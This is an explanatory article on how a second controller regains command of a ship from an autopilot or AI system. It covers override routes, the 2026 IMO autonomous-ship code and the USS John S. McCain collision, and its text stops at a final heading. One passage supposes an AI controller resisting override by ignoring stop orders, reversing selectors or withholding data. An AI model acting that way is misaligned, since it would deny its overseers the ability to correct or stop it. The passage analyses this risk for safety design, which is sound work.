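# Overriding a ship's AI: how a second controller regains command

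## What it takes to regain control of a ship from its controller

Overriding a ship's autonomous or remote system means taking over a function it is operating, such as steering or engine speed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines "override" in nearly the same way in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in 2026. The controller is the person or software whose commands currently move the rudder, engines or thrusters. It may be a helmsman, an operator ashore, an autopilot that only holds a compass heading, or an AI system that plans the route and keeps clear of other traffic. Merchant ships have carried autopilots for generations, and engineers have worked out in detail how a crew takes the steering back from one. Maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can operate to some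 degree without human interaction, are newer, and their software may control far more than the heading.

Rudders, thrusters and the machinery that moves them are actuators, which carry out commands. The controller with authority, in the engineering sense, is the one whose commands the actuators are carrying out at a given moment. Authority can be separate from legal command, since a captain may be fully responsible for a ship while a computer controls its rudder. An override channel is the path from a second controller to the actuators, or to the switch that selects which controller's commands they carry out.

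### From the compass to the rudder

Suppose a ship has drifted two degrees off course with its autopilot engaged. The gyrocompass measures the heading. *Course/track controls and indications*, teaching material from the Finnish university SAMK, describes an example ship, M/S MERSol, whose autopilot also uses data from a magnetic compass, a speed log, satellite positioning and the electronic chart. The autopilot compares the actual heading with the ordered one and calculates a rudder angle.

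That order then goes to a selector, which determines whose orders reach the stern. The steering stand described in the *T.S. Patriot State Engineering Manual*, written for a training ship, has a selector switch for three kinds of control: automatic steering from the gyrocompass, hand steering with follow-up, and hand steering without it. With follow-up, the helmsman sets an angle and the rudder stops when it gets there. The rudder otherwise keeps moving for as long as the helmsman holds the lever over.

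DNV, a classification society that studied ship steering for the European Maritime Safety Agency, divides the equipment after the selector into a control system that connects the bridge to the stern, a power unit such as an electric motor or hydraulic pump, and an actuator such as a hydraulic cylinder, which turns the rudder. A feedback unit on the rudder sends the actual angle back to the control system. The US federal rules in eCFR's *Steering Gear* (1995) require the main steering gear to move the rudder from 35° on one side to 30° on the other within 28 seconds at full service speed.

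The engine has a similar chain. A lever or computer sets the speed and direction of thrust, a remote control system transmits the order, and the engine or propeller executes it. On ships with azimuth thrusters (propeller units that rotate about a vertical axis), the steering and engine chains largely merge, because the same unit pushes and steers.

### Five routes for a second controller

A second controller can join this chain at several points. The further along it joins, the fewer parts it shares with the controller it must override.

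| Route | Point of entry | Parts in common with the first controller |
|---|---|---|
| Order the first controller to stop | Its own input | Its computer and software, and everything after them |
| Switch the selector | Between the controller and the steering or engine controls | The selector and everything after it |
| Command the actuator directly | At the steering gear or engine | The actuator, and usually its power unit |
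| Cut the power | A supply switch or engine trip | The supply and its switches |
| Oppose with other actuators | Outside the chain | The hull, and often the ship's electrical supply |

The easiest override to build is an order to stop, sent by a standby key or on-screen button that the controller's software reads and acts on. It works only as long as that software works, but it can look exactly like a real disconnect. On M/S MERSol, the officer can leave autopilot mode by flicking a switch or by moving one of the tillers, which overrules the autopilot, engages manual steering and sounds an alarm. The tiller's contacts might physically cut the autopilot out of the circuit, or they might only send a message for the autopilot to process, in which case the override still depends on the autopilot's software. An operator needs to know which arrangement is on board, and can find out only from the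 wiring diagram.

For conventional ships, regulators want a way to disconnect the autopilot. The steering rules in eCFR require a switch at the primary steering position that completely separates automatic equipment from the steering controls. IMO's *Unified Interpretation of SOLAS Regulation II-1/29* (2011), which explains part of the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), calls for "all-pole disconnection" of an autopilot's control circuit, meaning that the switch opens every conductor. An autopilot cut off this way can keep computing rudder angles, but they won't reach the steering gear. IMO still lets two steering control systems share one selector switch, provided that a plate or an air gap separates their circuits inside it.

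Bypassing the selector also removes that dependence. *NautoSteer Advanced Steering*, Anschütz's account of its own product, describes a tiller that moves the steering gear by switching a control voltage, with no further electronics in between, while the autopilot and the ordinary levers work through a data network. US rules require ships of 500 gross tons or more to have controls in the steering-gear compartment that keep working when the bridge controls fail. An operator's manual on Integrated Publishing's site describes one such arrangement, in which a switch in the steering-gear room transfers control from the pilothouse to a local unit.

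The location of the transfer switch affects who can regain control. New Zealand's *Maritime Safety Regulations* allow engine control to be transferred between the bridge and machinery spaces only from the machinery end, so the bridge cannot take control back from an engineer at the engine. In the US, eCFR's *Vital System Automation* (1988) similarly requires that manual control at the engine be able to override every remote and automatic control position.

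Cutting power does not require the controller's cooperation, but it has serious drawbacks. US rules require each steering control system to have a switch in the steering-gear compartment that disconnects the system from both its power source and the steering gear. For engines, the automation rules require a guarded, hand-operated trip that stops the machinery and is physically separate from all other systems.

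Blacking out the main switchboard may stop a misbehaving steering computer only briefly, because naval architects design steering to survive a blackout. Larger ships have a second source of steering power, which in one permitted arrangement comes on automatically within 45 seconds, and steering control systems must restart by themselves when power returns. The steering gear could therefore be live again within a minute, and so could the computer if it draws on the same supply. The crew can avoid this by using the local disconnect.

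Stopping the engine usually leaves a ship unable to steer, so it takes control away from the first controller without giving it to the second. According to DNV, a ship with a single propulsion line cannot steer after a complete loss of propulsion, although a conventional rudder still has some effect while the ship slows down.

Finally, a second controller can leave the first in place and try to counteract it, but this works poorly on ships. DNV found that on a vessel with two rudders, one rudder stuck at a large outward angle may leave the ship unable to steer even though the other works. Two hydraulic systems within a single steering gear can also oppose each other in a way that may lead to loss of steering. IMO calls this "hydraulic locking" and requires an individual warning for it unless the design makes manual action unnecessary. Bow thrusters offer limited help. DNV left them out of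 its study partly because they do not steer reliably over long distances, and US rules generally do not count a thruster towards a ship's required steering capability.

### Independence and common causes

Independence is the degree to which an override channel works without the parts, software and data of the controller it replaces. The automation rules in eCFR use a stricter, yes-or-no definition, in which independent equipment performs its function "regardless of the state of operation, or failure, of other equipment". They require the primary control, manual alternative, safety controls and alarms of a vital system to be independent of one another.

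Sensors are the main exception. Apart from certain propulsion sensors, the rules let these systems share sensors, which can lead to a common-cause failure, where a single fault or mistake disables both the main controller and its backup. If one compass feeds both the autopilot and the display the helmsman uses to steer by hand, a ten-degree compass error remains after the helmsman takes over, and the ship stays on the same wrong course even though the helmsman has full authority over the rudder. US steering rules guard against a related error by requiring a rudder-angle indicator that is independent of the steering control systems, so a fault in those systems should not also falsify the reading.

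Experts at a DNV workshop pointed out that adding backups makes systems more complex, which can itself cause failures, and that common-cause failures limit the benefit of backups. They also regarded steering gear as very reliable and thought errors on the control side were more common. This was expert opinion, not a count of failures. If they are right, the best place for an override channel is downstream of the control electronics, close to the steering gear.

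### Faulty, misunderstood, or holding on

People often say "the computer wouldn't give back control" about three different situations, and a channel that works well in one can be useless in another.

A controller may turn the rudder the wrong way because a sensor sticks, a wire breaks, or its program contains an error. The override has to bypass the faulty part, and almost any channel that does so will work if someone uses it in time.

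Alternatively, the controller works as designed but people misunderstand it. In 1994, the crew of China Airlines Flight 140 tried to continue a landing while the autopilot was in the mode for aborting one. The designers had programmed the autopilot not to yield to the manual controls in that mode. The crew and the autopilot worked against each other until the airliner stalled and crashed. The designers later changed the program so that the autopilot would always yield. More backup hardware would have done little to help, because the crew had misjudged what the autopilot was doing. The remedies are a clear display of who has authority, training, and a rule for conflicting commands that matches what people expect.

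The remaining possibility is a controller that tries to keep control, using whatever it can command to prevent an override. HAL 9000, the spacecraft computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a familiar fictional example. Such a controller could use any shared part of the system to resist. It could ignore an order to stop, reverse a software-operated selector, or withhold data that would alert the crew.

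Ordinary safety engineering does not test for a controller that acts to keep control. The US automation rules require that "single non-concurrent failures" in control, alarm or instrumentation systems must not prevent a vital system from operating or being restored to operation. That standard suits worn relays and broken wires, which rarely fail together and do not fail by design. A controller acting to keep control could disable several safeguards at once, at the worst time, so meeting the standard is little evidence of how a ship would fare against one.

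The accident record also lacks cases in which a machine was trying to keep control. In the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the machines were faulty or misunderstood. These accidents are good evidence about wiring, displays and reaction times, but only indirect evidence about an AI system that resists correction. If a crew cannot recover control from a machine that does not resist, it has little reason to expect to do better against one that does.

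### Enough time

A channel can be fully independent and still come too late. An override can succeed only if

$$T_{\text{harm}} > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{transfer}}$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the moment the controller starts to go wrong until harm becomes unavoidable. It ends well before the collision or grounding itself, because a loaded ship needs time and distance to turn or stop even under perfect commands. The times on the right follow one another. $T_{\text{detect}}$ starts at the same moment as $T_{\text{harm}}$ and lasts until a person or a monitoring system notices the problem. $T_{\text{decide}}$ runs from then until someone has understood it and chosen to intervene, and $T_{\text{transfer}}$ from that choice until the actuators obey the new controller. If detection produces an alert, the last two together make up the takeover time, the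 time from an alert to effective control.

A rudder that doesn't move as ordered is easy to detect, but a wrong order is harder. The steering alarms in IMO's 2011 interpretation check whether the rudder moves in the ordered direction, without too much delay, and to the ordered angle. If the controller orders twenty degrees towards a reef and the rudder promptly moves there, all three checks pass. Someone has to compare the ship's track with the chart to detect the error.

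SOLAS shortens the next two terms by requiring a person to be in position beforehand. According to shipinspection.eu's *What does SOLAS require regarding the use of steering gear at sea?*, a ship using automatic steering in dense traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous conditions must be able to change to manual steering immediately, and a qualified helmsperson must be ready to take over.

The time needed to transfer control depends heavily on how it is done. Large tankers must regain steering within 45 seconds of losing one of their hydraulic power systems. For many other ships, US rules allow up to ten minutes to recover from a single failure in the piping or a power unit. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 280 metres in 45 seconds and 3.7 kilometres in ten minutes. Under the definition in eCFR, the ten minutes start only when a crew member has arrived in the steering-gear compartment,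 so the time taken to walk there is extra. These limits cover machinery failures, not overriding a computer, but anyone taking control at the steering gear must also walk there first. The text that the Nippon Foundation reproduces requires emergency steering drills at least every three months, including direct control from the compartment and communication with the bridge.

So there is a trade-off between independence and speed. Channels on the bridge are quick to reach but tend to have more in common with the controller than the slower channels at the stern. In mid-ocean, with nothing nearby, a few minutes' walk may do no harm. In a narrow channel with half a minute to spare, only a device within arm's reach satisfies the inequality, which is the argument for putting a direct tiller on the bridge. Once the inequality fails, the ship has left its recoverable set, the situations from which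 a backup controller can still keep it safe. A crew can also increase the left-hand side before anything goes wrong by slowing down, since a ship at half the speed takes twice as long to reach a fixed obstacle ahead.

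## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

The steering rules for conventional ships assume that somebody on board can reach a tiller or, if necessary, walk to the stern, which is impossible on a ship without a crew. The master of such a ship may work from a remote operations centre (ROC), a site away from the ship that can control some or all of its functions. IMO spent nearly a decade working out what a master there should be able to do. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the resulting MASS Code, resolution MSC.595(111), at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July. The Code is not binding, so it uses "should" where a binding rule would use "must". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), member states can test the Code while preparing to make it mandatory under SOLAS.

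The Code covers cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, together with their operations centres, where the flag state (the country that registers the ship) considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships. IMO considers autonomy function by function, and the adopted text has no scale of autonomy levels, although Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, reported that the framework defines four. A ship with a full crew can come under the Code for a single autonomous function, such as collision avoidance. The ship's operating plan should identify who or what performs each such function, who supervises it and from where.

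Most of the rules on overriding are in Parts II and III of the Code. Part II contains principles that apply in every case, including those on human oversight, fallback and software. Part III covers particular functions, such as navigation and connectivity. A flag state may agree to waive chapters of this part, depending on what the ship does and how.

### Who may override what

The Code's definition of an override, in paragraph 4.28, covers remote as well as autonomous operation, so a remote operator can be overridden. An officer on board who takes the steering from a shore operator is performing an override, as is a shore operator who takes it from software. The definition also does not specify who must perform the override. IMO uses "agent" for a human or computer that performs or supervises control actions, so a backup computer that took the rudder from a failed navigation system would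 also fit the definition.

Under 8.7 of the code, the crew and remote operators in charge of a ship should be able to understand what its systems report, supervise them, and intervene or override them if required. They should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the task. Under paragraph 8.7.3, every ship should have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary, whatever the mode of operation. Under the software requirements in 10.7, people should be able to take over from the software or adjust its behaviour within a time that minimises risk and disruption.

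Only navigation has its own override clause. Under 16.5, people should be able to override an autonomous or remote navigation system from the places that can control navigation. The means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems they control, and immediate in effect. Machinery and anchoring gear have no such clause, so any requirement for an independent override of a shore-controlled engine would have to come from the older SOLAS rules or the Code's general principles on risk.

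### Losing the shore link

In a hypothetical case, a small container ship with nobody on board is travelling at 12 knots along a busy coast. Software steers the ship and keeps it clear of traffic while the master watches from a remote operations centre (ROC). The satellite terminal fails, and ten minutes later the ship's other connection, through a mobile network, begins to weaken.

Much of what happens next depends on decisions made before the voyage. Under 17.2, each phase of a voyage should have its own connectivity requirements, and the operating plan should rank the data so that the most important gets through when capacity falls. A single failure should not reduce capacity, so the mobile connection should have carried the full load when the satellite terminal failed. As the mobile connection fades too, the ship drops low-ranked data. If the company ranked commands above camera pictures,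 the master can still order a turn, but with a poorer view of where the ship would be heading.

IMO calls for monitoring of the ship's connection and for action when it fails, "including entering a fallback state when necessary". A fallback state is a predefined condition for when the ship can no longer operate within its planned limits. Whether the ship should enter one depends on its operational envelope, a description of its capabilities and limits that includes where it needs a connection. If the envelope allows the ship to proceed without a connection in its current waters, the lost link is only a "degraded state" and the ship continues. If the envelope requires a connection there, the ship should enter a fallback state.

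Paragraph 8.4 does not list fallback states. Anchoring, holding position or steaming slowly to a waiting area could all qualify, provided that the company has defined and risk-assessed them beforehand and that they can be tested. The ship's official record should show the conditions for entering each one, the planned response and, if there are several, the order in which the ship tries them. Under other clauses, machinery should tolerate a lost connection, and the anchoring gear should work autonomously or remotely during a fallback.

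The ship should also be able to notify its remote operators that it has entered a fallback state, but in this case the message cannot reach them. The master has a display showing that the connection is lost and the record of what the ship was designed to do next. The master can still warn the coastal traffic service and ask for help. If the ship cannot stay in the fallback state, contingency plans apply. Under the Code, a ship is in an "unsafe state" if it has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state and could cause an accident if nobody corrects it.

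If another operations centre has a working link and offers to take over, the transfer should follow paragraph 18.2.5. Only one place at a time can have control, displays at the centre and on board show which place that is, and the ship is never without control during the change. The display rule addresses a problem seen in the USS John S. McCain collision, where sailors were confused about which console had control of the steering.

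A broken link makes these conditions hard to meet together, because the original centre cannot confirm that it has given up control. Waiting for confirmation leaves nobody ashore in control, but if the ship does not wait, the original link may return while an operator there is still sending orders. Only equipment on board can resolve this, by accepting orders from the new centre and rejecting those from the old one until another transfer takes place. Even then, the original centre's display will be wrong until the connection returns. The Code does not prescribe such equipment, though it is hard to see how 18.2.5 could work in an outage without it.

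The duties in this example divide roughly as follows.

| Stage | Ship and its equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before sailing | Provide communications that survive a single failure | Define the envelope and fallback states, rank the data, approve the voyage plan |
| Link fading | Measure the connection and send high-priority data first | Watch the connection and be ready to take over |
| Link lost | Continue within the envelope or enter a fallback state, with power and machinery still working | Follow the contingency plans if the fallback fails, warn others, arrange help |
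| Transfer to another centre | Accept orders from one place only and show which | Pass on information; the new master gets to know the situation before accepting responsibility |

When the link fails, the ship does nearly all the immediate work itself. People contribute to controlling it mostly through what they decided and tested weeks or months earlier.

### How soon is "immediately"?

The Code does not give a numerical limit for "immediately" in 16.5, "ample time" in 8.7.4 or the time frame in 10.7, whereas conventional steering rules set several of their limits in seconds.

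In the inequality for a successful override, "immediately" restricts the transfer time, $T_{\text{transfer}}$, and "ample time" concerns the decision time, $T_{\text{decide}}$. An operator has ample time only if the alert comes early. If the operator needs two minutes to make sense of the traffic, the container ship, moving at 12 knots, travels about 740 metres before even an instantaneous transfer.

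Under the IMO code, an alert should sound when a critical system "is about to exceed" the conditions it was designed for, and the system should be able to detect whether it is still within them. Such alerts work for limits that a designer can foresee and an instrument can measure, such as wind speed, but they would not sound if the software misjudged a ferry's course in fair weather with every reading within its limits.

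A flag state can set a maximum takeover time for each phase of a voyage during approval. The company has to submit a plan for testing the ship, which should cover the timing of inputs, the reaction to faults and the fallback states, and simulation should not replace full-scale trials. The plan could include the takeover limits, and a surveyor could check them with a stopwatch. Researchers have started to measure how long remote operators need to take over, which would give the flag state a basis for the limits. But nothing obliges it to set any, and two flag states could accept very different delays for the same ship in the same channel.

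### An independent override from shore

The Code doesn't define "independent" either, although the US automation rules for conventional ships define it strictly. Its possible meanings depend on the path an order from shore takes. The order leaves a control station, crosses a satellite or radio link, reaches a receiver on board and travels through the ship's wiring to the selector switch.

Autonomous navigation software can steer without the shore equipment or the link. A designer can therefore make the override independent of the software, for example by giving it a separate receiver wired to a relay that disconnects the software's output, much as an all-pole switch cuts off a conventional autopilot. Software that had crashed or malfunctioned could not then block the order. However, the override would depend on the link, which can fail because of a gap in coverage, interference or a broken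 antenna while the faulty software keeps steering.

Clause 16.5 also applies to remote navigation systems, where independence is harder to achieve. If a fault garbles an operator's commands on their way to the ship, an override sent from the same desk over the same link will probably be garbled too. An independent override therefore needs another link with its own equipment at both ends, or a person on board. The master's display may also use the same radar as the software, just as a helmsman may use the same compass as the autopilot.

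The IMO code goes further on common causes of failure than the US standard, which considers single failures that do not coincide. Under paragraph 7.9, designers should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once and address them mainly with independent layers of protection, including fallback states. A flag state could reasonably read this as a reason to run the fallback program on a separate computer from the navigation software, since a single crash on a shared computer could disable both the controller and the fallback that protects the ship if the controller fails.

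Another way to reduce dependence on the link is to have the ship sail on only while it receives a regular signal from shore and enter a fallback state when the signal stops. The master can then halt the voyage by ceasing to transmit, but any long enough outage also halts the ship, perhaps in the middle of a traffic lane. Strictly, this is not an override under 4.28 either, because the fallback program is in charge and no person takes control.

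The word "independent" also has less force because of where it appears in the Code. The principles in part II, which apply in all cases, include a general ability to override, but independence and immediacy appear only in part III, as an "expected performance" attached to 16.5. A design can satisfy a part III requirement by meeting every expected performance, but existing IMO rules can also cover some or all of the requirement. Many of those rules assume that a crew is on board, and a switch within the crew's reach is independent enough for them.

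The Code considers an opponent who might try to keep control only in its security provisions, and that opponent is a human intruder. Under 12.4.3, if someone breaks into an ROC, a separate mechanism should isolate it and shut down its communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state or comes under control from elsewhere, and contact with the centre resumes only after someone has confirmed that it is secure. These precautions are sensible, but they also create a way to shut out the legitimate master. The Code does not specify whether a person or a program decides that a centre is compromised, and a faulty detector could cut off a secure centre even if no machine were trying to keep control. The hazards listed for risk assessment include software failure and cyber incidents, but not an AI system acting to prevent its own override.

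### The master ashore

The Code preserves the legal role of the master, a human who is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times. The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre (ROC), but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but a ship should have only one at any moment. The company's safety management system should maintain the master's "overriding authority", which here means the established principle that the master has the final say on safety, not the ability to override a machine.

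The law of the sea does not seem to forbid this. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, points out that the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a flag state to exercise effective control over its ships and to put each in the charge of a qualified master, but does not make the bridge the legal source of command. He also separates responsibility for operating the ship from the accountability of those who build or deploy its software, and both from legal liability, which the Code does not settle. If the container ship ran down a yacht during the outage, the Code would identify who was responsible for operating the ship safely, but not who should pay damages or face charges.

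His main worry is a "capability gap", where a person has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. When the link is lost, for example, the master remains responsible but no longer has the "means to intervene" in 8.7.3. If the fallback is safe, one could fairly argue that the master exercised control in advance by approving the voyage plan and accepting the fallback arrangements, much as a captain relies on standing orders while asleep. But if the ship anchors in the path of a tanker, the master is answerable for a situation that nobody ashore could see or change.

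Leite Neves da Luz finds provisions in the Code for closing the gap, covering information, time, lines of authority and records. The provisions on records are the most concrete. Ships should keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both remote operation and automated decisions. An investigator could then establish whether intervention was ever possible, though the records will not help a master during an outage. He also notes that UNCLOS calls for masters to help people in distress, so a master ashore needs a ship that can carry out a rescue.

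The gap could widen when one centre runs several ships. Each ship should have only one master at a time, but no clause in the Code limits a master to one ship. In an emergency, "dedicated human operators, including the master", should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A satellite failure could put several ships in difficulty at once, and a master responsible for three of them would have to choose among them.

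### Doubts from Singapore and the goal-based reply

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis for the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, Friedman (2026) finds the requirement of human oversight hard to reconcile with the definition of an autonomous ship. She worked from a late draft of the code because the final text was not yet public.

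The adopted Code applies "autonomous" to processes or equipment that determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A collision-avoidance program can do that for hours while a person remains able to interrupt it, just as an autopilot steers unaided beside a helmsman. But if operators must always be prepared to take over, they have to pay attention to a system designed to work without them. The Code gives little indication of how long a person can keep that up, beyond general rules on rest and attentive watchkeeping.

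Friedman also asks whether remote operation could be autonomous, with software ashore communicating with software on board. The adopted definitions do not rule this out, because although a "remote operator" is a qualified person, an agent at a remote location may be software. One program could therefore override another without anyone touching a control, so long as a human master remained responsible and able to intervene. Her other concerns are mostly not about control. For instance, a ship's sensors might unintentionally gather information about a coastal state and so endanger the ship's right of innocent passage, the right to cross another country's territorial sea.

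Defenders of the Code's open wording usually say that the Code is goal-based, meaning that it sets the outcome and leaves the technical solution to the designer. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis makes this case for DNV, a classification society with a business interest in assessing such ships. He argues that autonomy at sea takes too many forms for a single set of solutions, and that flag states should judge projects case by case while the rules mature. The argument has some merit, since a single time limit for "immediately" would be too strict for mid-ocean or too lax for a harbour entrance.

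However, the defence covers only part of the code. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* describes only part III as goal-based and parts I and II as prescriptive. "Ample time" appears in part II, where a reader would expect a definite rule. Even a goal-based rule needs a way to tell whether a ship has met the goal. Part III sets expected performances for this, but the one for an override is "immediately", which nobody can measure without a time limit. Kasimatis himself lists human intervention, connectivity and fallback among the questions still open.

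### From voluntary to binding

IMO intends to answer such questions through an experience-building phase, in which states and companies report how the Code works in practice. Work on a binding version is due in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO, several delegations at the May session thought these dates unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. The working group kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that it might have to reconsider that date. Another view noted at the session was that the Code does not deal sufficiently with connectivity and network governance and needs an oversight mechanism like the one for maritime distress communications.

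At the start of December 2026, the experience-building phase still had no framework, because the working group had run out of time to discuss one in May. The committee deferred the framework to its next session, MSC 112, which IMO's *Programme of Meetings for 2026* (2025) schedules for 7 to 11 December.

Leite Neves da Luz wants the experience-building phase to test attempted overrides under time pressure, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and transfers of control between centres. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine trips. Such tests could also supply the missing figures for "immediately" and "ample time". The draft instructions for MSC 112 include designing a reporting template and choosing its data fields, but they do not mention failed overrides.

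## USS John S. McCain, 2017: an override button nobody pressed

Just before 05:24 on 21 August 2017, an hour and a half before sunrise, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the bow of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The tanker struck the destroyer's side while sailors slept below. Ten of them died and 48 people were injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

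The crew, not an automated system, took steering control away from the helmsman. While moving throttle control to a neighbouring console, they accidentally moved steering there too, and nobody noticed. When the helmsman turned his wheel and the ship did not respond, he reported a loss of steering, although the steering gear was working throughout. An override button on the console would have given him back control of the rudder, but the crew did not press it during the two minutes when it could have helped most, because many of them misunderstood what it did.

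### Five stations and two modes

The McCain had a touch-screen system for steering and propulsion, which technicians had installed a year earlier. Sailors could steer from five stations, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. Four were on the bridge, including the helm and the lee helm, which were side by side. The fifth, aft steering, was near the stern. The sailor at the helm normally handled both the wheel and the throttles, but in demanding waters a sailor at the lee helm took over the throttles.

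How sailors transferred steering from one station to another depended on the mode. In computer-assisted mode, the usual one, steering orders went through a computer, and a transfer required a sailor at each of the two stations to press a button, as Miller, Rose and colleagues explained in a 2019 investigation for ProPublica. Backup manual mode used analogue circuits instead of the steering computer, and a sailor at any station could take the steering without asking the sailor who had it. The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* describe this as a standing offer, which a sailor at another station could accept from a drop-down menu.

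This was justified because sailors elsewhere would have to take control without approval if an attack destroyed the bridge and killed everyone on it. Unilateral transfer was therefore itself an override channel, and in backup manual mode it remained available even when the bridge was intact and fully crewed.

The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had chosen backup manual because he distrusted the software. It had issued 63 alerts that month, most about steering and most quickly resolved. After another false alarm at about 04:35, he ordered the change. This gave him a more direct path to the rudder, less dependent on the computer, but removed the rule that two sailors had to agree to a transfer. According to Miller and colleagues, neither he nor the Navy clearly understood this tradeoff.

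The helm and aft steering also each had a large red button labelled as an emergency override to manual. Pressing either button gave that station sole control of the steering.

### From 05:20:39 to the collision

At about 05:19, Sanchez saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time. He ordered the lee helm to take the throttles. He had not discussed this step at the planning meeting, and the crew had rarely practised it. The times below come from the U.S. Navy's timeline.

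| Time | Station with the steering | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | The steering leaves the helm and the rudders move to the centre |
| 05:20:47 | Lee helm | The lee helm takes the port throttle |
| 05:21 | Lee helm | The helmsman reports a loss of steering; officers send for sailors to man aft steering |
| 05:21:55 | Lee helm | The first sailor reaches aft steering |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | The lee helm takes the starboard throttle |
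| 05:22:05 | Lee helm | The captain orders 10 knots, but only the port shaft slows |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering | Aft steering takes control |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | The helm takes control back |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Aft steering takes control again |
| 05:23:44 | Aft steering | Right rudder has almost stopped the turn |
| 05:23:58 | Aft steering | Collision |

Investigators never established exactly how the steering was transferred. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and a third sailor at the console all denied touching anything that could have transferred it. The system's logs showed no malfunction, and the NTSB thought someone had probably used the lee helm station to take control of the steering.

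The helmsman had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder to counter a current. When the rudders centred, the ship began to drift left. Sanchez later recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while his ship turned. The indicator was correct, but he needed to know which station controlled the rudder. Each console showed this in a small box, in green text slightly larger than the type in an ordinary letter.

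The transfer also changed the steering mode. Professional Mariner quotes the NTSB as finding that the system went from backup manual to computer-assisted when the lee helm gained control. One sailor could move the steering away from the helm, but the ordinary procedure now required two to bring it back, and one of them, the lee helmsman, did not know he had control. Pressing the red button would have avoided that problem. The lee helmsman could also have steered from his own screen if anyone had realised he had control.

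The throttles turned the ship more than the rudder had. At the helm, they were "ganged", so moving one moved both. The system separated them during the transfer, and the lee helmsman had to gang them again by hand. He remembered ticking the box to do this, but the investigators found that the throttles had remained separate. When Sanchez ordered 10 knots, the ordered speed of the port shaft fell to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard shaft stayed at 87. The ship had turned about 14 degrees in the 85 seconds after steering control moved, and it turned another 33 over the next 80 seconds.

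Slowing down made the ship turn more sharply towards the tanker, when it should have given the crew more time. At 05:22:45, the executive officer noticed that the ship was not slowing as quickly as it should. Sanchez ordered 5 knots, and the lee helmsman slowed the port shaft further.

Meanwhile, the officers were trying to repair machinery that was not broken. The conning officer, who gives the steering orders, had the crew switch to the standby steering units, which took about 15 seconds and had no effect. The other remedy was to steer from the aft steering station, but the ship had no complete list of who should go there in an emergency, and the first sailor took most of a minute to arrive. Another 66 seconds passed before the station took control.

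### Twenty-six seconds of competing rescues

According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor pressed the red button at aft steering at 05:23:01. Someone deliberately had control of the rudder for the first time in more than two minutes. A sailor on the bridge, responding to the same order to give aft steering control, then pressed the red button at the helm. He believed this would send steering aft, but it took control away from the sailors there. After some hurried conversation, aft steering took control again at 05:23:27, 26 seconds after first taking it.

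The handovers also briefly made the turn worse, because the wheel at aft steering was not centred and the rudders swung 33 degrees to the left, towards the tanker. The U.S. Navy attributed this to a helmsman who took control without checking the rudder position on his console. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau traced the angle to a steering test at the aft station, after which nobody returned the rudder to zero before changing modes.

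They then applied 15 degrees of right rudder. The ship was almost on a steady course 17 seconds after aft steering regained control, but the tanker hit it 14 seconds later. Professional Mariner credits the bridge with this recovery, but according to the Navy's timeline, aft steering controlled the rudder from 05:23:27 until the collision.

The takeover time, from the helmsman's report to effective control, was nearly two and a half minutes. He had noticed quickly, within about 20 seconds, that his wheel had no effect. Nearly all the delay came from a wrong diagnosis and a slow, contested transfer of control.

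### Why the crew left the button alone

According to the tenth of the 27 NTSB findings that PassageMaker reprints, the crew would have regained control and "would have likely avoided the collision" if they had pressed the override button at the console when the steering seemed to fail.

The Navy's figures make this credible. At 05:21, the McCain was little more than a degree off its course, both shafts were turning at the same speed, and the tanker was over 500 metres away. When the crew finally applied right rudder, it helped stop a much faster turn within seconds. The lee helmsman might still have slowed only one shaft, but a helmsman with a working wheel could have steered against the imbalance.

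Pressing the button was also the first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering, as Paradies (2019) notes in a summary of the NTSB report. The crew did not press it because many of them thought it transferred steering to the stern. Nobody knows how this belief arose or why it was so common. The lee helmsman told investigators that the instruction booklet on the bridge did not match the current version of the system. The button's label, "emergency override to manual", did not help either, because it names a mode rather than a location.

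Given that belief, leaving the button alone was reasonable. Nobody was at aft steering until 05:21:55, so by the crew's understanding, pressing it before then would have given control of the rudder to an empty compartment. Pressing it made sense to them only once sailors were at the stern, and by then it took control away from the people who could have steered.

Accounts differ on whether anyone pressed the button on the bridge. Professional Mariner reports that nobody did. The U.S. Navy's timeline does not mention the button, but it shows the helm taking control in backup manual at 05:23:16, which fits the mistaken press Miller and colleagues describe. The NTSB's finding holds either way, because it concerns the moment two minutes earlier when the steering seemed to fail.

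The button was a well-engineered override. One press immediately put the ship in a mode that did not rely on the steering computer. A surveyor testing it in harbour would have found no fault.

### Design, training and fatigue

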